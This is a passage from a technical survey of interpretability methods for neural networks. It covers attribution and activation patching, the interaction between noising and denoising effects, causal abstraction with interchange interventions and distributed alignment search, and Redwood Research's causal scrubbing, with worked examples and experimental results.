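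An explanation can have a high share and still leave out some of the parts involved. Suppose a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components. An explanation that names only a bare majority scores perfectly because the remaining components cannot change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat their measure as evidence that a set of paths is sufficient, rather than complete.

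### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. That is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but expensive for millions of neurons or connections. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects together with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

$$Y(b, M(s)) - Y(b, M(b)) \approx (M(s) - M(b)) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{b}$$

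Attribution patching takes one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation used to get gradients during training. Its estimate is a product, as in Baron and Kenny's regression method, but attribution patching measures the second factor separately for each input.

In the example with $y = x + m + 2xm$, the gradient with respect to $m$ is $1 + 2x$, so the estimate is +1 in one direction and −3 in the other. Both are exact because $y$ is linear in $m$ when $x$ is fixed. Attribution patching can fail when the output is nonlinear in the patched activation. In the network from the first section that finds the larger of two numbers, neuron $Y_1$ receives −2 on the input (3, 5), and ReLU turns this into 0. Replacing the −2 with the 6 from the input (7, 1) raises the output from 5 to 8, but the gradient of ReLU at −2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Attribution patching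 takes less computation than activation patching but tries to measure the same effect, so its results also differ between the two directions.

### Which inputs to compare, and how to measure the output

Earlier papers on patching corrupted their prompts and scored the output in different ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much these choices matter in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They compared the noise used in causal tracing with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They scored the output by the probability of the correct answer, the logit difference, and KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. All their experiments used denoising.

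For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of matching prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak almost disappeared with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, up to four times as strong.

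Some of the difference arises because noise damages the rest of the model. On clean sentences about Mary and John, the Name Mover Heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, which exchanged the roles of the names, they attended to the newly correct name in the same way. After noise, they gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean model's value) but only about half after noise (0.49), probably because the heads that should have used the restored signal were no longer working normally.

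Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found something similar with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise reduced this to 82.5%, whereas inserting the head's activation from a prompt with another number left it at 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the preceding token is a number, which is information that noise removes but another number preserves. The two experiments therefore measure the effects of different causes, and inserting the activation from another number is the better choice for studying how the model uses the number's size.

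The choice of output measure can also hide components. After token replacement, the probability of the original correct name was only 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most that much. Patching head 11.10, one of the two that work against the correct name, lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a drop of about 0.027, so they missed it. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected the head with it.

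The words they corrupted also affected which heads they found. When they corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the Name Mover Heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three Name Mover Heads with nearly every combination of method and measure, but none of the S-Inhibition Heads. The two corruptions remove different information, so different heads restore the answer.

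They also examined restoring several layers together, a common practice in work on factual recall. For three, five and ten MLP layers, the highest joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sums of the separate effects. They therefore suggest patching single layers first and attributing any joint effect to the whole group. When matching prompts exist, they recommend token replacement and the logit difference. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they left the comparison of denoising with noising to later work.

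### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, made that comparison after working out from mediation analysis what each direction of patching measures. They prove that the noising effect, counted as the loss it causes, equals the denoising effect plus an interaction. With $a$ for the clean and $a'$ for the corrupted input, the interaction is

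$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

In the worked example this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, the contribution of $2xm$. In a transformer, the running total carries information around every component. Later layers are nonlinear, so a component's effect usually depends on the rest of that total.

Following the epidemiologist VanderWeele, they call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. For a change from corrupted to clean, Pearl's natural indirect effect is their pure indirect effect. By their own proof, denoising experiments, including causal tracing, do not contain the interaction, despite their claim that it has been present in every patching study. The noising effect is the correct indirect effect of the reverse change, but it is misleading if readers take it for the component's contribution by itself.

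In statistics, Robins and Greenland had separated the two quantities in 1992, when they distinguished pure from total effects. The difference between a total and a pure indirect effect is exactly the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit VanderWeele's 2013 paper with making the interaction a separate term, because it divides a total effect into direct, indirect and interactive parts. Language-model researchers also knew of the problem, since Vig and colleagues had stated a no-interaction condition in 2020 and checked it. Systematic measurement of the interaction in transformers was new in 2026.

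The size of the interaction depends on how much the change of input alters the component, how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the later layers bend. The exact expression is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the two changes and $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output in the region between the runs. In the worked example, the corresponding second derivative is 2 and both changes are 1, which again gives 2. If the later layers are linear in that region, the interaction is zero. If the two inputs are very similar, it is small.

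Experiments on five tasks in GPT-2 small support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their noising effect and by their denoising effect, and compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names swap roles | 0.919 |
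| Gender bias | The test from Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was sometimes much worse in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction on Winobias, where only one pronoun changes. Their own correlation of 0.603 for gender bias fits this explanation less well, but the ranking covers all heads, including many with near-zero effects whose order may be mostly noise.

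The indirect object circuit makes the consequences concrete, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do. On 1,000 pairs of sentences with unrelated names as the corruption, the effects on the logit difference included:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
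| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | +0.197 | +0.991 | +0.794 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads because it can write "Mary" into a run that otherwise has no information about that name. But noising the head in a clean run hardly lowers the logit difference, and head 9.6 even appears harmful under noising. Path patching had still identified both heads from clean runs because it holds the other heads fixed, which prevents them from compensating.

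Head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. It helps the model detect that "John" occurs twice, and removing it from a clean run seriously hurts performance. Restoring it in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol has almost no effect, because the Name Mover Heads have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy. A list of the 26 heads with the highest denoising scores would include only one of the nine heads that detect repetition. A list by noising scores would include all nine but leave out head 9.6 and one of the backup heads that behave like Name Movers.

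Averages also hide large differences between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

Patching several heads together also measures interactions among them, which their separate effects would not predict. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was gone, because those heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

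The interaction score of a single head also does not show which other heads it works with. Backup heads with negative scores do not always matter more after the Name Mover Heads are removed, even though a negative score suggests redundancy. The removal made almost no difference for three of the four backup heads that behave like Name Movers. Head 10.2 did act as a backup, and its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction score is only −0.07. To find such relationships, researchers have to remove heads in combination, as Wang and colleagues did. They could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but the number of larger groups soon becomes too great to test them all.

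## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Activation patching measures how much a component affects the output, but researchers cannot tell from the size of the effect what the component represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and patching one neuron changes its answer by 6. The neuron might hold the third number, the sum of the first two, or the sum of all three. To tell these apart, researchers need a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation and a way to check it against the network. Causal abstraction provides the standard for this check, though its developers mostly had other systems in mind, such as gases, brains and elections.

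### When a summary fails

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that diets which raised it led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use this as an example of a bad summary. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Raising either by 20 points raises the total by 20, so the effect on heart disease depends on which one a diet raises. Temperature is a better summary, because someone who heats a litre of gas can predict its pressure without tracking any of its roughly 10²² particles.

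*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) had already given a rule for building good summary variables from data. Two detailed states belong to the same class if bringing about either one has the same effect. To intervene on the summary variable, a researcher can put the system into any detailed state in the chosen class. Under this rule, a state with high LDL and a state with high HDL belong to different classes even when their total cholesterol is equal.

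They tested an algorithm based on this rule on 100 simulated neurons that responded to images. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm 80% of the time. The other neurons also fired rhythmically half the time, regardless of the image. From 10,000 images and the neurons' responses, the algorithm recovered the four relevant kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and of response. It ignored the rhythm of the other neurons, whereas grouping similar recordings would have split each kind of response in two.

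### The commuting condition

Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two given causal models are consistent with each other. Their answer uses two translations. The function $\tau$ (tau) turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The function $\omega$ (omega) turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. For models without randomness, the condition is

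$$\tau\big(M_L(i)\big) = M_H\big(\omega(i)\big) \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

where $M_L(i)$ is the state that the detailed, low-level model reaches under intervention $i$, and $M_H$ is the simple, high-level model. On the left, one intervenes on the detailed model and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and carries it out on the simple model. Both must give the same answer. Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for probability distributions, and call a simple model that meets it an exact transformation of the detailed one. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) gives the idea in brief: interventions and transformations commute, i.e. their order does not matter.

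Total cholesterol fails because both diets translate to the same intervention. The right-hand side is therefore the same for both diets, but the left-hand side has more heart disease for one diet and less for the other.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example of a successful abstraction. A campaign can show either, both or neither of two advertisements to 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and those within a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simple model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group and records only which side won. The two models' predictions agree for any choice of advertisements, but the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. Setting the vote of voter 3 has no obvious counterpart in the simple model, which contains only group totals.

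Beckers and Halpern also showed that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If two models each have only one possible starting condition and permit no interventions except doing nothing, each is an exact transformation of the other, even if they have nothing in common. In another example, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are independent in the other. If the only allowed interventions on the second model set both variables to the same value, the models again count as exact transformations of each other. This is possible because the researcher may choose $\omega$ freely, and can match setting $X_1$ in one model with setting both variables in the other.

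They therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$ and require every state of the simple model to correspond to some detailed state. Their most restrictive version, constructive abstraction, also requires $\tau$ to divide the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that the simple model ignores. Each high-level variable's value depends only on its own group, and every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the detailed one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and particularly useful for AI models.

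Constructive abstraction excludes some natural summaries, such as describing an object by its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and its potential energy near the ground, $9.81\,mh$. Each energy needs its own group of low-level variables, and the groups can't overlap, but the mass $m$ would have to belong to both. Changing only the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, so no single intervention on the energies matches it. The two energies are a valid abstraction in a weaker sense, if the only allowed interventions set mass, speed and height together.

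### Testing the condition on a network

This condition is difficult to apply to a neural network because nobody knows $\tau$ in advance. A researcher may suspect that some activations represent "the sum so far is 9" without knowing which numbers represent 9 in the network. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, got around this with the interchange intervention. In the network, it is the same operation as activation patching. The researcher copies the activations from a run on a source input, for which the variable should be 9, into a run on another input. If the hypothesis is correct, the copied numbers represent 9. The researcher then sets the variable in the high-level model to the value it takes on the source input and compares the outputs of the network and the high-level model.

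In 2020 Geiger, Richardson and Potts described their method as "not yet formally grounded". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected it to constructive abstraction. The high-level model can be much sparser than the network, in which nearly everything depends on everything else. Activation patching by itself has no high-level model, so it gives no prediction of what the output should be after activations are swapped. Redwood Research later used a closely related operation, resampling ablation, in causal scrubbing.

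Their example is a network that adds three digits. In the high-level model $C$, the first step is $S = x + y$ and the second is $S + z$. Let $L$ be the location in the network $N$ that supposedly holds $S$. For every base input $b$ and source input $s$, the hypothesis requires

$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

where the subscript means that $L$ or $S$ takes the value it has on $s$. Take the base (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source (4, 5, 9). The high-level model sets $S$ to 4 + 5 = 9 and adds the 3 from the base, which gives 12. Suppose, however, that the network adds $y + z$ first, and that $L$ is the unit holding this sum. On the source the unit is 5 + 9 = 14, the network adds the 1 from the base, and the output is 15. That one mismatch is enough to reject the claim that this unit holds $x + y$.

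A single match proves much less. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6). The prediction is again 12, but the network that computes $y + z$ first also gives 12, because 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The equation must therefore hold for all pairs of inputs. There are 1,000 inputs with three digits, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. For four kinds of unit, the results would be:

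| What the unit at $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Pairs that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| $y + z$ | 15 | 12 | 6.7% |
| $x + y + z$ | 18 | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6.7% |

The unit in the last row could still contain the value of $x + y$. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which one neuron always equals the sum of the first two numbers but has an output weight of zero. Another neuron adds all three numbers and produces the answer. A probe trained to predict $x + y$ from the unused neuron would be perfectly accurate, but swapping that neuron's value leaves the output at 6.

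They also compared their method with integrated gradients, which assigns each neuron a number for its contribution to the output. In a network that adds four numbers, one neuron holds the sum of the first two and another holds the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both sums are 7, so both neurons get a score of 7 although they add different inputs. The size of a patching effect also doesn't show which inputs a neuron adds, but a comparison with the high-level model can.

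### Interchange intervention accuracy

The last column of the table is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each alignment, the share of swaps after which network and high-level model give the same output. For a set $P$ of pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,\,s)\, \in\, P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers need a measure of partial success. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had relaxed the theory itself in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which allows the two sides of the commuting condition to differ by a limited distance. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use interchange intervention accuracy to quantify approximate abstraction.

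A unit's score should be compared with the score of a unit that has no effect on the output. This baseline is only 6.7% in the addition example, because the output can take 28 values. It is 50% in a task with two possible answers if the network always answers correctly and the high-level model predicts a changed answer for half of the pairs. An accuracy of 60% would be weak evidence in that task but strong evidence in the addition network.

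A score of 100% on all pairs shows that every intervention on the high-level variable has an equivalent intervention at $L$. In the addition example, this means that the values at $L$ determine $x + y$ as far as the output is concerned, that the network uses them, and that any information about $z$ at $L$ does not affect the output. If the location aligned with $z$ also passes, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability methods single out one explanation, similarly takes a perfect score for all variables to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models.

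But a perfect score does not prove that the network has already added $x$ and $y$ at $L$. Suppose $L$ holds $10x + y$, which stores the two digits side by side, and a later layer adds them. Inserting the value from (4, 5, 9), which is 45, into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Every other swap also matches its prediction, so the hypothesis that $L$ holds $x + y$ scores 100%, as would the more detailed hypothesis that it holds both digits. To distinguish the two hypotheses, a researcher has to swap parts of what $L$ contains, for example only the digit $x$.

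A simpler model that maps the three digits directly to their sum, with no intermediate variable, is also a correct abstraction of any network that adds correctly. So a perfect score shows that an explanation is compatible with the network, but not that it is the only such explanation or the most informative one. The score also covers only the tested inputs, which for language are always a tiny sample. Swapping one variable at a time can also miss errors that appear only when several change together.

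### Entailment and negation in BERT

The 2020 experiment concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Flowers are plants, so "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". Negation reverses the entailment, so "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers". Geiger, Richardson and Potts built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 such sentence pairs, by replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun is within the scope of "not".

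Their main model was BERT, which they first trained on SNLI, a standard inference dataset. It classified 94.4% of the MoNLI pairs without negation correctly, but only 2.2% of those with negation, because it treated both kinds alike. They then trained it on some of the negated pairs and tested it on negated pairs with different nouns. It got 90.0% of these right, and its accuracy on SNLI fell slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5%.

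The high-level model is a short algorithm with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns. If the sentences contain "not", the algorithm reverses the relation. Otherwise, it returns the relation unchanged. Geiger, Richardson and Potts considered 36 places where BERT might store this variable (12 layers at each of three tokens). Probes did not help them choose among these places because the relation could be decoded with high accuracy at 34 of the 36.

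An interchange intervention might start with a negated base pair that goes from "trees" to "elms", where the first sentence entails the second. The intervention replaces BERT's activations at one location with those from a source pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", where the relation between the nouns is reversed. If that location stores the relation, BERT should now answer that the second sentence does not follow.

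After trying some swaps at each location, the researchers identified the third layer, at the noun of the second sentence, as the most promising place. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, and looked for subsets in which every swap between members gave the answer the algorithm predicted. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$.

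This rules out luck, but the largest subset is less than 4% of the dataset and contains only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. Geiger, Richardson and Potts see this narrow range of nouns as a sign that the subset is a coherent region of meaning. It could equally mean that BERT handles certain groups of nouns in this way and has no general variable for the relation. The researchers conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" the theory, and note that their search was not exhaustive, so larger subsets may exist at this location or elsewhere.

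The 2021 study used a harder inference task, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" that combine several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. The high-level model was a tree in which each variable is the relation between two matching phrases. BERT reached 88.5% on the test set, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network, reached only 46.3%. For each of 14 variables and each candidate location, Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran a million swaps between 1,000 examples and searched for the largest subset of examples on which the high-level model was an exact abstraction. BERT had a sizeable subset for almost all variables, and the BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. The relation between the two object phrases matched best in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence, whereas probes had found it at nearly every location.

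BERT's training makes this result less surprising. Besides whole sentences, the training data contained the matching phrases and the correct relation for each, which are the values of the variables the experiment later looked for. Without these extra examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment is still informative, because a network could learn to label the phrases without using those relations when it judges whole sentences. But it does not show that BERT would learn this structure from sentences alone.

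### Variables spread over many neurons

These experiments swapped whole vectors of activations at one position, and the theory behind them assigned each high-level variable its own group of neurons. A network may not store variables so neatly. Suppose that in the addition network two neurons hold

$$A = 3S + 4z, \qquad B = 4S - 3z$$

and the output is $(7A + B)/25$, which equals $S + z$. On the base (1, 2, 3), $S$ and $z$ are both 3, so $A$ is 21 and $B$ is 3. On the source (4, 5, 9) both are 9, so $A$ is 63 and $B$ is 9. Swapping $A$ alone gives an output of 17.76, swapping $B$ alone gives 6.24, and swapping both gives 18. None of these is the predicted 12, although the network does compute $S$.

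The solution is to swap a direction. $3A + 4B$ equals $25S$, and $4A - 3B$ equals $25z$. If we set $3A + 4B$ to its source value and keep $4A - 3B$ at its base value, $A$ becomes 39, $B$ becomes 27, and the output is $(273 + 27)/25 = 12$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. Geiger and others introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to replace the brute-force search through candidate sets of neurons. It applies a rotation $R$ to the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

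$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1 - m) \odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big]$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that belong to the variable and 0 for the rest. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the high-level model as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, in which some of the remaining coordinates hold activity that does not matter for the behaviour.

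In the original method, researchers had to find the number of coordinates for each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca, lets the entries of $m$ take values between 0 and 1 and learns them together with the rotation.

This goes beyond constructive abstraction, because $A$ and $B$ each contribute to both $S$ and $z$. An ordinary intervention replaces a neuron's rule entirely, so it cannot change $S$ without also overwriting $z$. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory with interventionals, which compute a new rule from the old one and can therefore keep part of it. Some families of interventionals behave like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, in this example $S$ and $z$ instead of $A$ and $B$.

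The 2023 experiments with DAS found perfect alignments for variables that represent whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. However, the directions that seemed to encode entailment broke down into parts that encoded the identity of each word, much like the unit that stores $10x + y$ instead of $x + y$. The representation of equality did not break down into representations of the two objects.

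## Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether a particular location in a network holds a particular variable. They do not test the other claim in most explanations, that everything left out makes no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published on 3 December 2022, describes a way to test both claims together and give the whole explanation a single score. The work consists of a main post, an appendix and two reports on experiments with small transformers.

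The main post starts with the complaint that researchers invented new checks for every explanation. Meng and colleagues edited a fact and tested whether GPT-2 then behaved as if the new one were true. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average. A 2022 paper on induction heads from Anthropic gave six lines of evidence. To judge such work, a reader has to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, which becomes impractical with larger models and more researchers. Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, in which software automatically checks a program against a stated rule.

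### The three parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour to explain is the average of some function $f$ over a dataset. Usually $f$ is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, so that the question becomes why the model does well on these inputs. A hypothesis then has three parts:

1. a graph $G$ of the network's calculation, which must give the same result as $f$ on every input in the dataset
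2. a simpler interpretation graph $I$, whose nodes are features that a person can understand
3. a correspondence $c$, which assigns to each node of $I$ its own node of $G$. Wherever an arrow connects two nodes in $I$, an arrow must also connect their counterparts in $G$.

Researchers may rewrite the network in any way that leaves its results unchanged. For example, they can split a head's output into its component along one direction and the remainder, and treat only that component as important. They can also write the output as a formula's prediction plus an error, and treat the error as unimportant. Any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis.

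The correspondence does not specify how an activation encodes a feature. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give a node in $I$ the same value, its counterpart's activations in $G$ on those inputs should be interchangeable.

### The algorithm on an example

In the main post's example, each input has three numbers and a label. The network has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into D, and $f$ compares D with the label. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of the two is. The third number and node C do not matter under this hypothesis.

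If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. The first kind replaces an activation with one the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. The same is true of D, but not of B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. The second kind changes whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A can receive the second and third numbers from any input, B can receive the first and third numbers from any input, and C can take its value from any input.

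The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At every important node it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on that node's feature, and then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. All unimportant inputs to a node come from one random example. A run for the reference input (5, 6, 7), whose label is True, might go like this:

| Node | Requirement | Input drawn | What the node then receives |
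|---|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | The values of A, B and C below |
| A | First number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 9, 1) | (4, 2, 5), with 2 and 5 from a random input |
| B | Second number not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 6) | (0, 2, 8), with 0 and 8 from a random input |
| C | None | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |

D combines these three activations, and $f$ compares the result with the label of the reference input. B receives a 2, although the second number of the reference input is 6. The hypothesis allows this because only the answer to "is either above 3?" has to stay the same at D.

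In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same three numbers. Here each receives its own set, so the algorithm in effect runs a treeified network, like the one in path patching. It visits each node once for every path from that node to the output, without writing out the tree. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the explanation, as Redwood's researchers acknowledged in a comment.

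Repeating the run many times gives an average called the scrubbed expectation, which should be close to the model's normal average if the hypothesis is accurate. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* proves that the algorithm randomizes the inputs as much as the hypothesis permits. It draws them from the maximum-entropy distribution in which each important node still receives each combination of feature values as often as in normal runs.

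### Why other inputs instead of zeros or averages

Redwood calls the replacement of an activation by its value on another random input resampling ablation. The more common alternatives were zero ablation and mean ablation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put all three in one form, as ways to replace an activation $A$ with a value that is independent of the input $X$:

$$A = 0, \qquad A = E[A(X')], \qquad A = A(X')$$

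where $X'$ is drawn separately from the same data.

The choice of replacement activation depends on what "this part doesn't matter" means. Redwood takes it to mean that the network may depend on the general distribution of the activation but not on which input produced it. Resampling fits this reading because it preserves the distribution and destroys the connection to the input. If the phrase instead meant that the network never uses the activation, one could replace it with a huge number. That would break almost any real model, even where the part has nothing to do with the behaviour, because later layers rely on activations staying within their usual range.

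Suppose an activation $m$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the output is $5 + m^2$. The output is always 6, so the sign of $m$ is irrelevant. Resampling $m$ leaves the output at 6, but mean ablation sets $m$ to 0, a value it never takes, and lowers the output to 5. This illustrates the appendix's first objection, that replacing activations with zeros or averages can put the network in a state it never learned to handle.

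Another objection is that such states can distort the score in either direction. If setting an irrelevant component to its mean happens to raise a model's outputs, mean ablation will appear to hurt performance on data where the model already guesses too high and improve it where the model guesses too low.

Zero ablation can also mislead when a model has backup mechanisms. A model trained with dropout might normally use modules M1 and M2 but switch to M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Zero-ablating M2 would then activate the backup and make M2 look unimportant. Resampling gives M2 a normal-looking but wrong value, so the backup stays off and performance falls.

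Resampling avoids unusual values but can still produce unusual combinations of them. In the earlier network that finds the larger of two numbers, for example, a copied value made $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ positive together. Redwood's researchers saw part of this problem. They thought the inputs to a treeified network should keep some of their usual correlations, but were not sure which ones mattered.

### Results on two small transformers

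The first test was a transformer with three layers of two heads that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings it is right 99.99% of the time. Redwood's hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth is never negative. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information, and measured the results by the percentage of loss recovered:

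$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, 0.0003, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels, 4.30. A hypothesis that changes nothing scores 100%, and one that treats the model's answers as unrelated to its inputs scores 0%.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
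|---|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same, plus how head 2.1 checks each position (without the details for 1.0 and 2.0) | 0.68 | 84% |
| All claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

Scores fall as hypotheses become more specific because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, and small errors add up. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 different strings in one run: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for everything else.

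These percentages overstate how well the hypotheses do. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of about 0.57. That scores 87% on Redwood's scale, so two of the four hypotheses in the table do worse than a constant guess. Scores are this high because the baseline pairs the model's answers with the wrong labels, and the model is so confident that this produces a very large loss. Redwood defends this baseline in the appendix on the grounds that the aim is to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. One of the researchers later conceded that they should have reported the comparison with a constant guess. He still thought the explanation was meaningful, and expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's overconfident outputs would make them much better than a constant guess.

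A hypothesis can also score high while missing something obvious. The researchers first tested a version in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and it recovered 88%. They knew from earlier work on the model that the heads also check the first parenthesis, and adding this check raised the score to 93%. They could not have inferred from the 88% score alone that a check was missing.

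The second test was induction, the completion of repeated text, in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. The simplest hypothesis was that the induction head's query and value come directly from the token embeddings, while its keys come from first-layer attention to the preceding token. On web text chosen so that induction would often help, this hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss.

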